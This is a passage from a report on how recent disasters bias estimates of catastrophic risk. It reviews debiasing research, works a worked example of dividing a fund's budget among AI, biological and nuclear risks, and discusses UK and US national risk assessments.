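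These results are hard to apply to catastrophes, partly because Brier scores differ very little between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0018. That difference is a twenty-fifth of the gain from training in the middle weeks of year 1, yet a threefold difference in the estimated risk of a pandemic could change a budget. The tournament questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average. Researchers can test longer forecasts, but they must wait years to score them. *Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock et al., 2023) uses predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Nobody could fully score those predictions until 2022.

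Starting with a base rate can also cause errors, because people tend to stay close to the first number they consider. A judge who also counts the milder influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 will start at almost 5 percent instead of 2 percent, and may not adjust enough. Asking for rates from two reference classes should help. For AI, which has no past catastrophes to count, judges could start from the estimate they gave before the latest incident.

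### Naming the causes that people forget

After a disaster, people estimating risks may focus on how it happened and forget other ways one could happen. One remedy is to list the main causes of each risk before asking for probabilities.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how easily people overlook missing causes. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. Some people saw six main causes and a category for all other problems. Others saw a shorter tree without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief such as vandalism. Everyone divided 100 failures among the categories in front of them. The researchers then repeated the test with mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. These are the average answers:

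| Cause | Public, full tree (93 people) | Public, short tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, short tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 10.8 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 24.8 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 2.5 | not shown |
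| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

People with the short tree should have put all the missing causes under "other", raising it to 46.8 for the public and 44.1 for the mechanics. The public's figure rose only to 14.0, so they moved about 16 percent of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. The mechanics moved about 41 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the public, which seems a little harsh given these figures, though there were few mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing causes but still didn't adjust enough.

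Forgetting may not explain the whole effect. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that availability was a major cause but that ambiguity sometimes added to the effect. For example, someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a loose starter cable as a battery problem.

The figures treated as correct for "other" also come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people gave inconsistent answers, but it doesn't show which answers were more accurate.

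People judged a cause about equally important whether a fault tree named it or described it in detail, so a short list of every main cause may work as well as a detailed one. An office could ask specialists in each risk to write the list, then ask someone else what is missing. Nuclear engineers have needed this kind of check too. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

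### When a longer list inflates a risk

Listing causes can also make people overestimate a risk. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) found that people judge an event more likely when it is described in more detail, and less likely when the alternatives are described in more detail. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to find the longer version more likely.

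The fault-tree researchers also found that people attributed about 30 percent more failures to a cause when it was split into two branches. If the same thing happened when a board divided $100 million, a risk that would get $33 million as one item would get about $43 million as two.

After the Congo outbreak, staff will probably write more about biology than about anything else, which could easily bias the board towards it. A paper that lists wildlife markets, hospital infections, laboratory leaks and bioterrorism but says only "nuclear war" favours biology before the board has considered any evidence. A paper on AI could have the same problem if it described ten ways to lose control of a system. The office should divide each risk into about the same number of parts and describe them in about the same detail.

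A survey can ask for the total risk first and the parts later. Suppose a judge gives a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic pandemic within ten years, then 2 percent for a natural one, 2 percent for a laboratory accident and 1 percent for an attack, which add up to about 5 percent. The judge may have forgotten laboratories at first, in which case 5 percent is the better estimate, or may have given each part too much weight because it was listed separately. Only a discussion of the judge's reasons can settle which. Tversky and Koehler found that splitting an event into parts had a smaller effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it might help to ask how many of 1,000 similar decades would include a pandemic.

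Splitting a risk into parts can also make some solutions look better. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) told students about a vaccine that would cut their chance of disease from 20 to 10 percent. When the vaccine was described as protecting half the people who took it, 40 percent said they would get vaccinated, compared with 57 percent when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains. Similarly, a board may prefer a grant that eliminates the threat from Bundibugyo virus to one that reduces the total risk from all viruses by the same amount.

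### Looking further ahead

People often treat a small yearly risk as if it were zero. One remedy is to give the probability over a longer period. If the chance of a flood is 1 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 25 years is

1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22

or 22 percent.

Stating risks over a longer period could matter because people may be less willing to insure against rare losses, even large ones. In one insurance game, players could pay $500 to insure a farm against each of several hazards, all with the same average loss of $495. When there was a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980, 73 percent of players bought insurance. When there was a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, only 33 percent did. Slovic and colleagues reported that lengthening the period made people in the laboratory more willing to insure against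 rare losses, but their 1985 paper doesn't give the size of the effect.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* tested whether people are more willing to wear seat belts when they read the risks of driving over a lifetime instead of a single trip. The 79 participants were mostly students. One group read that about one trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The other read the risks over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving, which are about 1 percent for death and 33 percent for at least one disabling injury. In the first group, 10 percent expected to change how often they wore a belt, while 39 percent of the second expected to wear one more. Support for compulsory belts or air bags was 54 percent in the first group and 78 percent in the second.

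But each group read an argument along with its numbers. The first group read that wearing belts was "just not necessary" and the second that it was "quite important", so the experiment can't show how much the longer period alone affected their intentions. It also measured only what people intended that day. Slovic and Norman Schwalm later made advertisements about the lifetime risk and showed them to several hundred volunteers, according to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*. According to the 1985 paper, television and radio messages of this kind can increase actual belt use, which is better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

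Stating a risk over a longer period corrects an error when someone has rounded a small risk down to zero, and it can also correct a misunderstanding. In Insurance Journal, a Swiss Re employee recommends telling homeowners about "a greater than 1-in-5 chance" of flooding in 25 years, because they may think a "1-in-100-year flood" can't happen in their lifetime. Swiss Re has an interest in selling insurance, but the advice is sound for people who would otherwise ignore the risk.

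Stating a risk over a longer period merely adds alarm if the cost of protection still covers a shorter one. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage and insurance costs $1,350 a year. Comparing one year's premium with a 22 percent chance of losing $100,000 over 25 years makes insurance look cheap. But 25 years of insurance costs $33,750, compared with average flood damage of $25,000. Insurance may still be worth buying, because few households could afford the loss, but the choice is much closer than it first looked. Seat belts take little time over any period. Even buckling up 40,000 times, at three seconds each, takes only about 33 hours and reduces a 1 percent risk of death.

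A longer period can also confuse a comparison between risks. If one risk is 1 percent a year and another is 4 percent, the second is four times as likely each year. Over 25 years, the chances are 22 and 64 percent, so the second looks less than three times as likely. A longer period also makes an update after a disaster look larger in percentage points, since an increase from 1 to 1.9 percent a year becomes one from 22 to 38 percent over 25 years. An office should show both periods for every risk and never compare a yearly figure for one with a 25-year figure for another. For AI, it also needs a separate estimate for each period, because the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant.

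### Considering the opposite

People can also write down why their estimate might be wrong before they commit to it. Mellers and colleagues list this among the promising ways to improve probability judgments, citing a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Karvetski and colleagues found some support for it in forecasters' explanations, where the best forecasters more often weighed competing views and used "however" more than "moreover". This is a correlation, like their result on comparison classes.

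After a disaster, anyone estimating a risk should give reasons the estimate might be too high and reasons it might be too low. A board that looks only for signs of panic could reject a justified increase. For the Congo outbreak, one reason for a lower estimate is that Ebola outbreaks have never become pandemics. A reason for a higher estimate is that governments may be less able to contain a virus than previously assumed.

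### Training people against particular biases

Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect on bias. In two experiments, people either watched an educational video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent both times.

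The experiments covered six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), but not availability. A board member who has had this training might search more fairly for evidence about the next pandemic, though the results don't show that a recent pandemic would influence the member less.

In a field test published in 2019, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge trained 290 graduate students either before or after the students solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students didn't know that the case was a test of their training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the solution that confirmation bias favoured. This is encouraging because people often fail to use a lesson when nobody reminds them of it. But it was again a test of confirmation bias, and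 the timing of the training depended on course schedules, not random assignment.

Organisations can adopt training long before anyone has tested it. After intelligence failures, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques meant to reduce bias. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* says that the number of these techniques has soared and repeats other researchers' complaint that little effort has gone into testing them. In the first year of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues tested scenario training, which taught forecasters to imagine more possible futures and resembled the methods intelligence analysts already used. It worked better than no training but less well than probability training.

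Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, chose calibration training instead. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* described its plans for a calibration game for staff, which it later released to the public. Such a game could help a grant-maker notice that only 70 percent of the forecasts it makes with 90 percent confidence come true, but it would not help the grant-maker notice that its staff have thought too much about one outbreak.

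### Remedies proposed for judgments about AI

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review ways to reduce bias in decisions about AI. They expect availability to make people overestimate the dangers of AI in some cases and underestimate them in others. Their remedies range from methods with experimental support to suggestions:

| Remedy | Support they cite | Use they propose for AI |
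|---|---|---|
| Show probabilities as graphs | An experiment in which graphs reduced base-rate neglect | Show policymakers the risks of different scenarios |
| Let people draw samples from a probability distribution | An experiment in which this improved probability judgments | Let students explore possible paths of AI development |
| Remind people to ask whether information is true | A study in which reminders improved their assessments | Use reminders when people read about AI |
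| Vary the order of a list | Its use for candidates' names on ballots | Give each board member the options in a different random order |
| Think of more options before choosing | General advice on important decisions | Have developers record several risks before choosing which to work on |
| Limit repeated messages | None for this remedy | Have social media count how often users see similar claims |

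The support is for the method in general, and Roy-Stang and Davies call for experiments to test whether the biases work as they predict in decisions about AI. The reminders in the third row prompt people to check a particular claim, while a warning about availability leaves them to work out which of their beliefs availability has affected. A reminder wouldn't help much with a true report of a terrible outbreak.

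Varying the order in which people consider the risks is the easiest of these methods to adopt. It does not make any one person less biased, but if six board members each consider AI, biological and nuclear risks in a different order, no risk gains from always coming first.

### How strong the evidence is

The methods are in order of how well the evidence supports them, starting with the strongest.

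| Method | Best evidence | How long the gain lasted | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in probability, including base rates | Randomised tournament; scores improved by 6–11% (Chang and colleagues) | Months | Short-term questions; no separate test of base rates |
| Games and videos about particular biases | Two experiments and a field test | At least two months | Did not cover availability |
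| Naming forgotten causes | Fault-tree experiments with the public and mechanics (Slovic and colleagues) | Tested in single sessions | No check against actual failures; splitting causes can inflate them |
| Looking further ahead | Seat-belt experiment with 79 people; later broadcasts (Slovic and colleagues) | Unclear | Each group also read a persuasive argument |
| Considering the opposite | A laboratory experiment and forecasters' explanations (Karvetski and colleagues) | Unclear | Good forecasters may differ in other ways |
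| Warning people about availability | Experiments that found almost no benefit (Lichtenstein and colleagues) | No gain to last | Doesn't tell people how far to adjust |

None of these experiments tested whether a method improves estimates of catastrophic risk just after a real disaster. Researchers could test this with a panel whose members already give regular estimates for AI, biological and nuclear risk. After the next disaster, they would randomly split the panel in two. One half would read an account of the disaster and give new estimates. The other half would first write down historical rates, or their own earlier estimates where no rates exist, then do the same. Both halves would also divide $100 million among the risks, and answer again six months later.

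With about 63 people in each group, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would require about 175 in each. Before seeing any answers, separate analysts would calculate how large a change in views the disaster justified, so that the researchers could measure how far each group's answers were from that figure. The researchers would need to repeat the study after a disaster that revealed a new mechanism, because a method that only stops people from changing their minds would look effective after an ordinary outbreak but fail when a large change was justified.

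## Setting a budget after a disaster: a worked example

The disaster in this example is invented, because the Congo outbreak has not become a pandemic. A fund spends 40 percent of its $100 million annual budget on AI risk, 40 percent on biological risk and 20 percent on nuclear risk. A pandemic then kills millions of people, and two months later the staff propose giving 65 percent to biological risk. AI and nuclear risk would split the rest two to one, as before. The fund's numbers are all illustrative, and a board using the method would have to supply its own.

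### The allocation rule

The best split depends on how quickly further grants for the same risk become less useful. A common assumption is that the benefit grows logarithmically with spending, so every doubling does the same amount of good. Going from $20 million to $40 million then does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs twice as much.

Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this is roughly what happens in a field with many problems of enormously varying difficulty, if the hard ones are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. If people start with the easiest, each group of ten brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

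Under this assumption, spending *x* on a risk does an amount of good that rises in line with

*w* × ln(*x*)

where *w* is the risk's weight. The weight is the size of the risk (probability times severity) multiplied by its tractability, meaning how much of the risk each doubling of spending removes. The next dollar does *w*/*x* of good, and in the best split it does equal good on every risk, so *w*/*x* is the same for all three. Each risk's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its weight.

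If the old budget was right, the weights were 40, 40 and 20. A board that merely inherited its split should estimate the weights from scratch.

### Testing the staff proposal

Suppose the fund had put the chance of such a pandemic at 1 percent a year, and one then happened within five years. By the earlier formula for adding one event to the record, the estimate rises by a factor of 1.19 with the strong prior, which is worth 500 years of evidence, and by 1.90 with the weak prior, which is worth 100. If nothing else has changed, the biological weight rises by the same factor. These are the illustrative results:

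| Risk | Old weight and share | Strong prior: weight | Strong prior: share | Weak prior: weight | Weak prior: share | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 40 | 37% | 40 | 29% | 23% |
| Biological | 40 | 47.5 | 44% | 76 | 56% | 65% |
| Nuclear | 20 | 20 | 19% | 20 | 15% | 12% |

The biological share with the strong prior, for example, is 47.5 divided by 107.5.

The proposed 65 percent share exceeds the warranted share by 21 percentage points with the strong prior and 9 with the weak one. A 65 percent share would require a biological weight of 111, which is 2.8 times the old value. For the new pandemic estimate alone to account for that increase, the fund's earlier estimate would have to rest on the equivalent of only 48 years of evidence. The board should ask the staff to defend the factor of 2.8, because it is easier to debate than a percentage of the budget.

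The board also needs to know how much a mistake would cost. One way to measure this is to ask how much of a perfectly divided $100 million the fund could lose and still do as much good as it would with the wrong split:

| Biological share (illustrative) | Cost if the strong prior is right | Cost if the weak prior is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | $0.4 million | $5.0 million |
| 50% | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
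| 65% (staff proposal) | $8.6 million | $1.7 million |

If the weak prior is right, keeping the current budget is a worse mistake than accepting the proposal. A board that can't decide between the priors could choose 50 percent and lose very little, whichever one is right.

### Reasons the answer could change

Those results assume that only the pandemic estimate has changed, that returns are logarithmic, and that no one else funds work on these risks. The next table shows the share the fund should give to biological risk when one assumption is dropped at a time.

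| Illustrative change | Strong prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% |
| Benefits grow with the square root of spending | 48% | 71% |
| Other funders spend $100 million on the old split and don't react | 48% | 72% |
| Governments put $50 million into the same biological projects | 16% | 34% |
| Biological grants achieve twice as much this year | 61% | 72% |

The logarithmic rule is a convenient approximation. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, supports it with data on drug approvals, industrial costs and the history of research, but none of it measures catastrophic risk. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the rule can fail early or late in a field's development, or when one success is worth far more than the rest. Either exception could apply here, because AI safety is a young field and a single arms treaty could outweigh decades of smaller nuclear projects.

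In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers worked on 100 problems in parallel, each 5 percent harder than the one before. Doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, which matches square-root returns, while the logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the rule works better in a field with plenty left to do. If returns do diminish more slowly than the rule predicts, a fund with a weak prior should give biology more than the staff asked for.

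The fund's best allocation also depends on what other funders spend on the same problems. If they spend as much as the fund and never adjust, the fund has to make the adjustment for both, which is a good reason for a large shift. After a real pandemic, though, governments are more likely to add money quickly. Their extra $50 million brings total spending to $150 million, and under the weak prior, 56 percent of that, or $84 million, should go to biology. Governments have already supplied $50 million, so the fund should add $34 million, less than it spent before the pandemic. If they supplied more than about $127 million, it should add nothing. The fund should count only government money that pays for work it would otherwise have supported, such as research on preventing the next pandemic, and not money for hospital beds or emergency tests.

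The discovery of a new mechanism could justify the staff's figure by itself. Suppose the fund's 1 percent estimate consisted of 0.8 percent for natural pandemics and 0.2 percent for laboratory accidents. Investigators then trace the pandemic to a routine procedure, used in hundreds of laboratories, that is ten times as dangerous as anyone thought. The laboratory part rises to 2 percent and the total to 2.8 percent, which supports a biological share of 65 percent. Most of the extra money should go to laboratory safety, and a proposal to spend it on vaccines would need a separate justification. If investigators found that an AI system had helped someone design the pathogen, the AI weight might rise as well. Doubling both weights would give AI and biology 44 percent each, and the whole cut would come from nuclear risk's share.

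### Paying for a political window

After a disaster, a government may briefly consider measures it had refused for years. A grant that helps officials write a law on laboratory safety might achieve far more in the months after a pandemic than in an ordinary year. This increase in tractability can justify a surge in biological funding even if the probability of another pandemic hasn't changed. If biological grants achieve three times as much as usual for a year, the biological weight is 120 and the best share for that year is 67 percent.

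If the pandemic estimate has also risen, a smaller boost from the political window is enough to justify the staff's 65 percent. Biological grants would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much as usual with the weak prior, and 2.3 times as much with the strong prior. Nobody seems to have measured how much more a grant achieves in a political window, so the board has to judge this case by case.

The argument is also easy to abuse, because someone can claim that a window has opened after any disaster. The staff should name the measure, the people who can adopt it and the date by which they are likely to decide. Birkland's research on focusing events suggests that the staff should also ask whether organised groups already have a proposal ready. According to Byline Times (2023), for example, British officials had drafted a pandemic bill years before COVID-19, but the government shelved it.

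A fund that can move money between years can pay for the window with less damage to its other work. Suppose the multiplier is three for one year and the fund has $500 million to spend over five years. With a fixed $100 million a year, AI funding drops from $40 million to $22 million in the window year, a cut of 44 percent. If the fund can spend early, applying the logarithmic rule to each year's work separately gives biology $103 million in the window year and AI $34 million every year. AI grantees lose slightly more money over the five years, but they face a steady cut of 14 percent instead of a sudden one that could close them down.

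### Rules to adopt before the next disaster

People who have just lived through a pandemic are badly placed to decide how much it should influence them. A fund can settle some of the procedure beforehand:

| Rule | Illustrative version | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Change the split only in January, and keep a small reserve for emergencies | A real warning has to wait |
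| Multi-year funding | Promise grantees three years of support | Less money is free when a large change is justified |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Reopen the split if an outside panel's median estimate doubles | Nobody writes a trigger for a surprise |
| Minimum shares | Give each of the three risks at least 15 percent | A weak programme survives |
| Written reasons | Record whether probability, severity, tractability or other people's spending has changed | Staff write good reasons for a choice they have already made |

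A minimum share does little harm under the logarithmic rule. In the laboratory example, the best nuclear share is just under 12 percent, and keeping it at 15 percent instead does about as much harm as losing $0.5 million of the $100 million budget. The minimum lets the fund keep staff and grantees who know the subject, which matters if the nuclear estimate rises next.

The UK's preparations before COVID-19 show what can happen without such protection. From 2005, officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, but they still paused some pandemic work to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to The Independent, Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the COVID-19 inquiry that this no-deal planning was why officials had not finished work arising from an earlier exercise. Two expert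 witnesses found that the government had delayed or paused a "significant majority" of the pandemic-specific work in a readiness programme that began in 2017.

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, defended the choice in openDemocracy's *Deputy PM defends pause of pandemic prep to plan for no-deal Brexit*. His defence was reasonable, since leaving without a deal was a definite possibility and could have happened soon. The paused work might also have helped less than it seems, because so much of the planning was for influenza. But a required minimum number of pandemic staff would have forced ministers to find at least some of the people for no-deal planning elsewhere.

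There is little direct evidence that any of the five rules reduces distortion. Nobody seems to have compared similar funders with and without them. An audit by the National Audit Office examined how British government bodies use risk management in their decisions, but not whether the overall spending on risk management was good value.

### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's public list of serious risks, usually with a likelihood and impact for each. It works a little like a minimum share, because someone has to consider every risk on the list even when it hasn't been in the news. PRIO's *National Risk Assessments* credits the British and Dutch assessments with influencing political priorities.

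The British experience with COVID-19 is less encouraging. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found too little connection between the government's risk assessments and its plans, so the government had not built enough capacity for testing, tracing and isolation. The assessment was also too narrow. In 2019 officials assumed that an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people in Britain, but that an outbreak of any other new disease would kill about 200. They based the smaller figure on the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak. Like Kates's flood-plain residents, they used a recent event to judge how bad a future one could be.

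The inquiry recommended planning for a range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that ministers agreed planning shouldn't rest on one scenario alone, but kept a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the benchmark for general planning. The inquiry was right that officials can dismiss unlikely events too easily. The allocation rule partly guards against this because it multiplies probability by severity, so an unlikely event can still get a large weight if it would be severe enough.

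Since 2025, British officials have also been able to revise a risk in the register whenever they have better evidence, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This gets new information into the register sooner, but also makes it easier for the latest event to shape priorities. The July 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). One of them, a failure of digital resilience, draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Officials also studied the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, yet they kept a national power outage in Britain at low likelihood, so they don't automatically raise a risk's rating after a dramatic event.

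A fund can't just copy its weights from the register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic as having a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and a catastrophic impact. But officials assess malicious risks over two years, not five, and they treat AI as a long-term risk in a separate analysis with a different method. The likelihood bands are also wide. A pandemic estimate of 1 percent a year comes to 4.9 percent over five years, just inside the 1 to 5 percent band. Updating with the strong prior raises the five-year figure to 5.8 percent, and updating with the weak prior raises it to 9.2 percent. Both results fall in the 5 to 25 percent band, so they would look identical in the register, although they support quite different budgets.

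### The US assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022, sets a fixed schedule for reports to Congress, with the first due within a year and another every ten years. Its text, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, calls for expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also calls for estimates for each major threat "where reasonably feasible and credible".

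The first assessment was published around the end of October 2024, ten months after its deadline, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. Ten years is also a long time to wait for a new assessment of AI, given that ChatGPT came out only weeks before the act passed. But the law did make analysts study risks that no recent disaster had brought to mind, including supervolcanoes and asteroids.

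*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares six risks by how each could unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. It concludes that the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI all appear to be rising, though with little confidence about how much the AI risk would change.

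They chose not to focus on probabilities because the evidence was too thin for several of the six risks, and because the risks arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than useful. For nuclear war this century, they cite estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80 percent. Their approach is sensible for finding ways to reduce each risk, but it doesn't help much with dividing money among the risks.

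Evidence that the assessment has changed any agency's spending is hard to find. The public may support this kind of planning, at least in New Zealand. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, surveyed 1,012 New Zealanders and found that 66 percent wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophic risks, while 60 percent supported a body to monitor and report on them. But the respondents didn't have to give up anything in return, and American voters have rewarded disaster relief more than preparedness.

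### Signs of distortion a year later

The fund can't judge its decision by whether another pandemic has happened, because even under the weak prior's higher estimate, the next year has about a 98 percent chance of passing without one.

The best check is to compare the weakest biological grants the fund made with the strongest AI and nuclear applications it turned down, ideally without telling reviewers which ones were funded. Under the staff's proposal, the next dollar would do more good if spent on AI or nuclear risk than on biology, about 1.5 times as much with the weak prior and 2.3 times as much with the strong one. Reviewers should be able to see a gap that large in the applications. A cruder sign of the same problem would be that biological programmes can't spend their money while good nuclear groups are closing.

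The board should also reread the written reasons for the increase. If they describe only how terrible the pandemic was, and not what the fund learned about future risk or what its grants could achieve, the increase probably came from dread. Another warning sign is if almost all the money went to work on the pathogen that caused the pandemic, unless that pathogen is still the main danger. If the staff justified the increase by a political window, the board should check whether the officials they named ever considered the measure. The measure could have failed even if the window was real, but if nobody in government remembers considering it, the window probably never existed.

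A rapid return to the old budget is also suspicious, because two quiet years lower the weak prior's estimate only from 1.90 to 1.87 percent. If the biological share has dropped from 65 percent back to 40, and neither a large government programme nor the end of the window explains the drop, the fund probably gave biology too much at first and too little afterwards.

A board is most clearly underreacting if it nearly doubles its estimate of pandemic risk, records no change in tractability or other people's spending, and still approves the same 40 percent.
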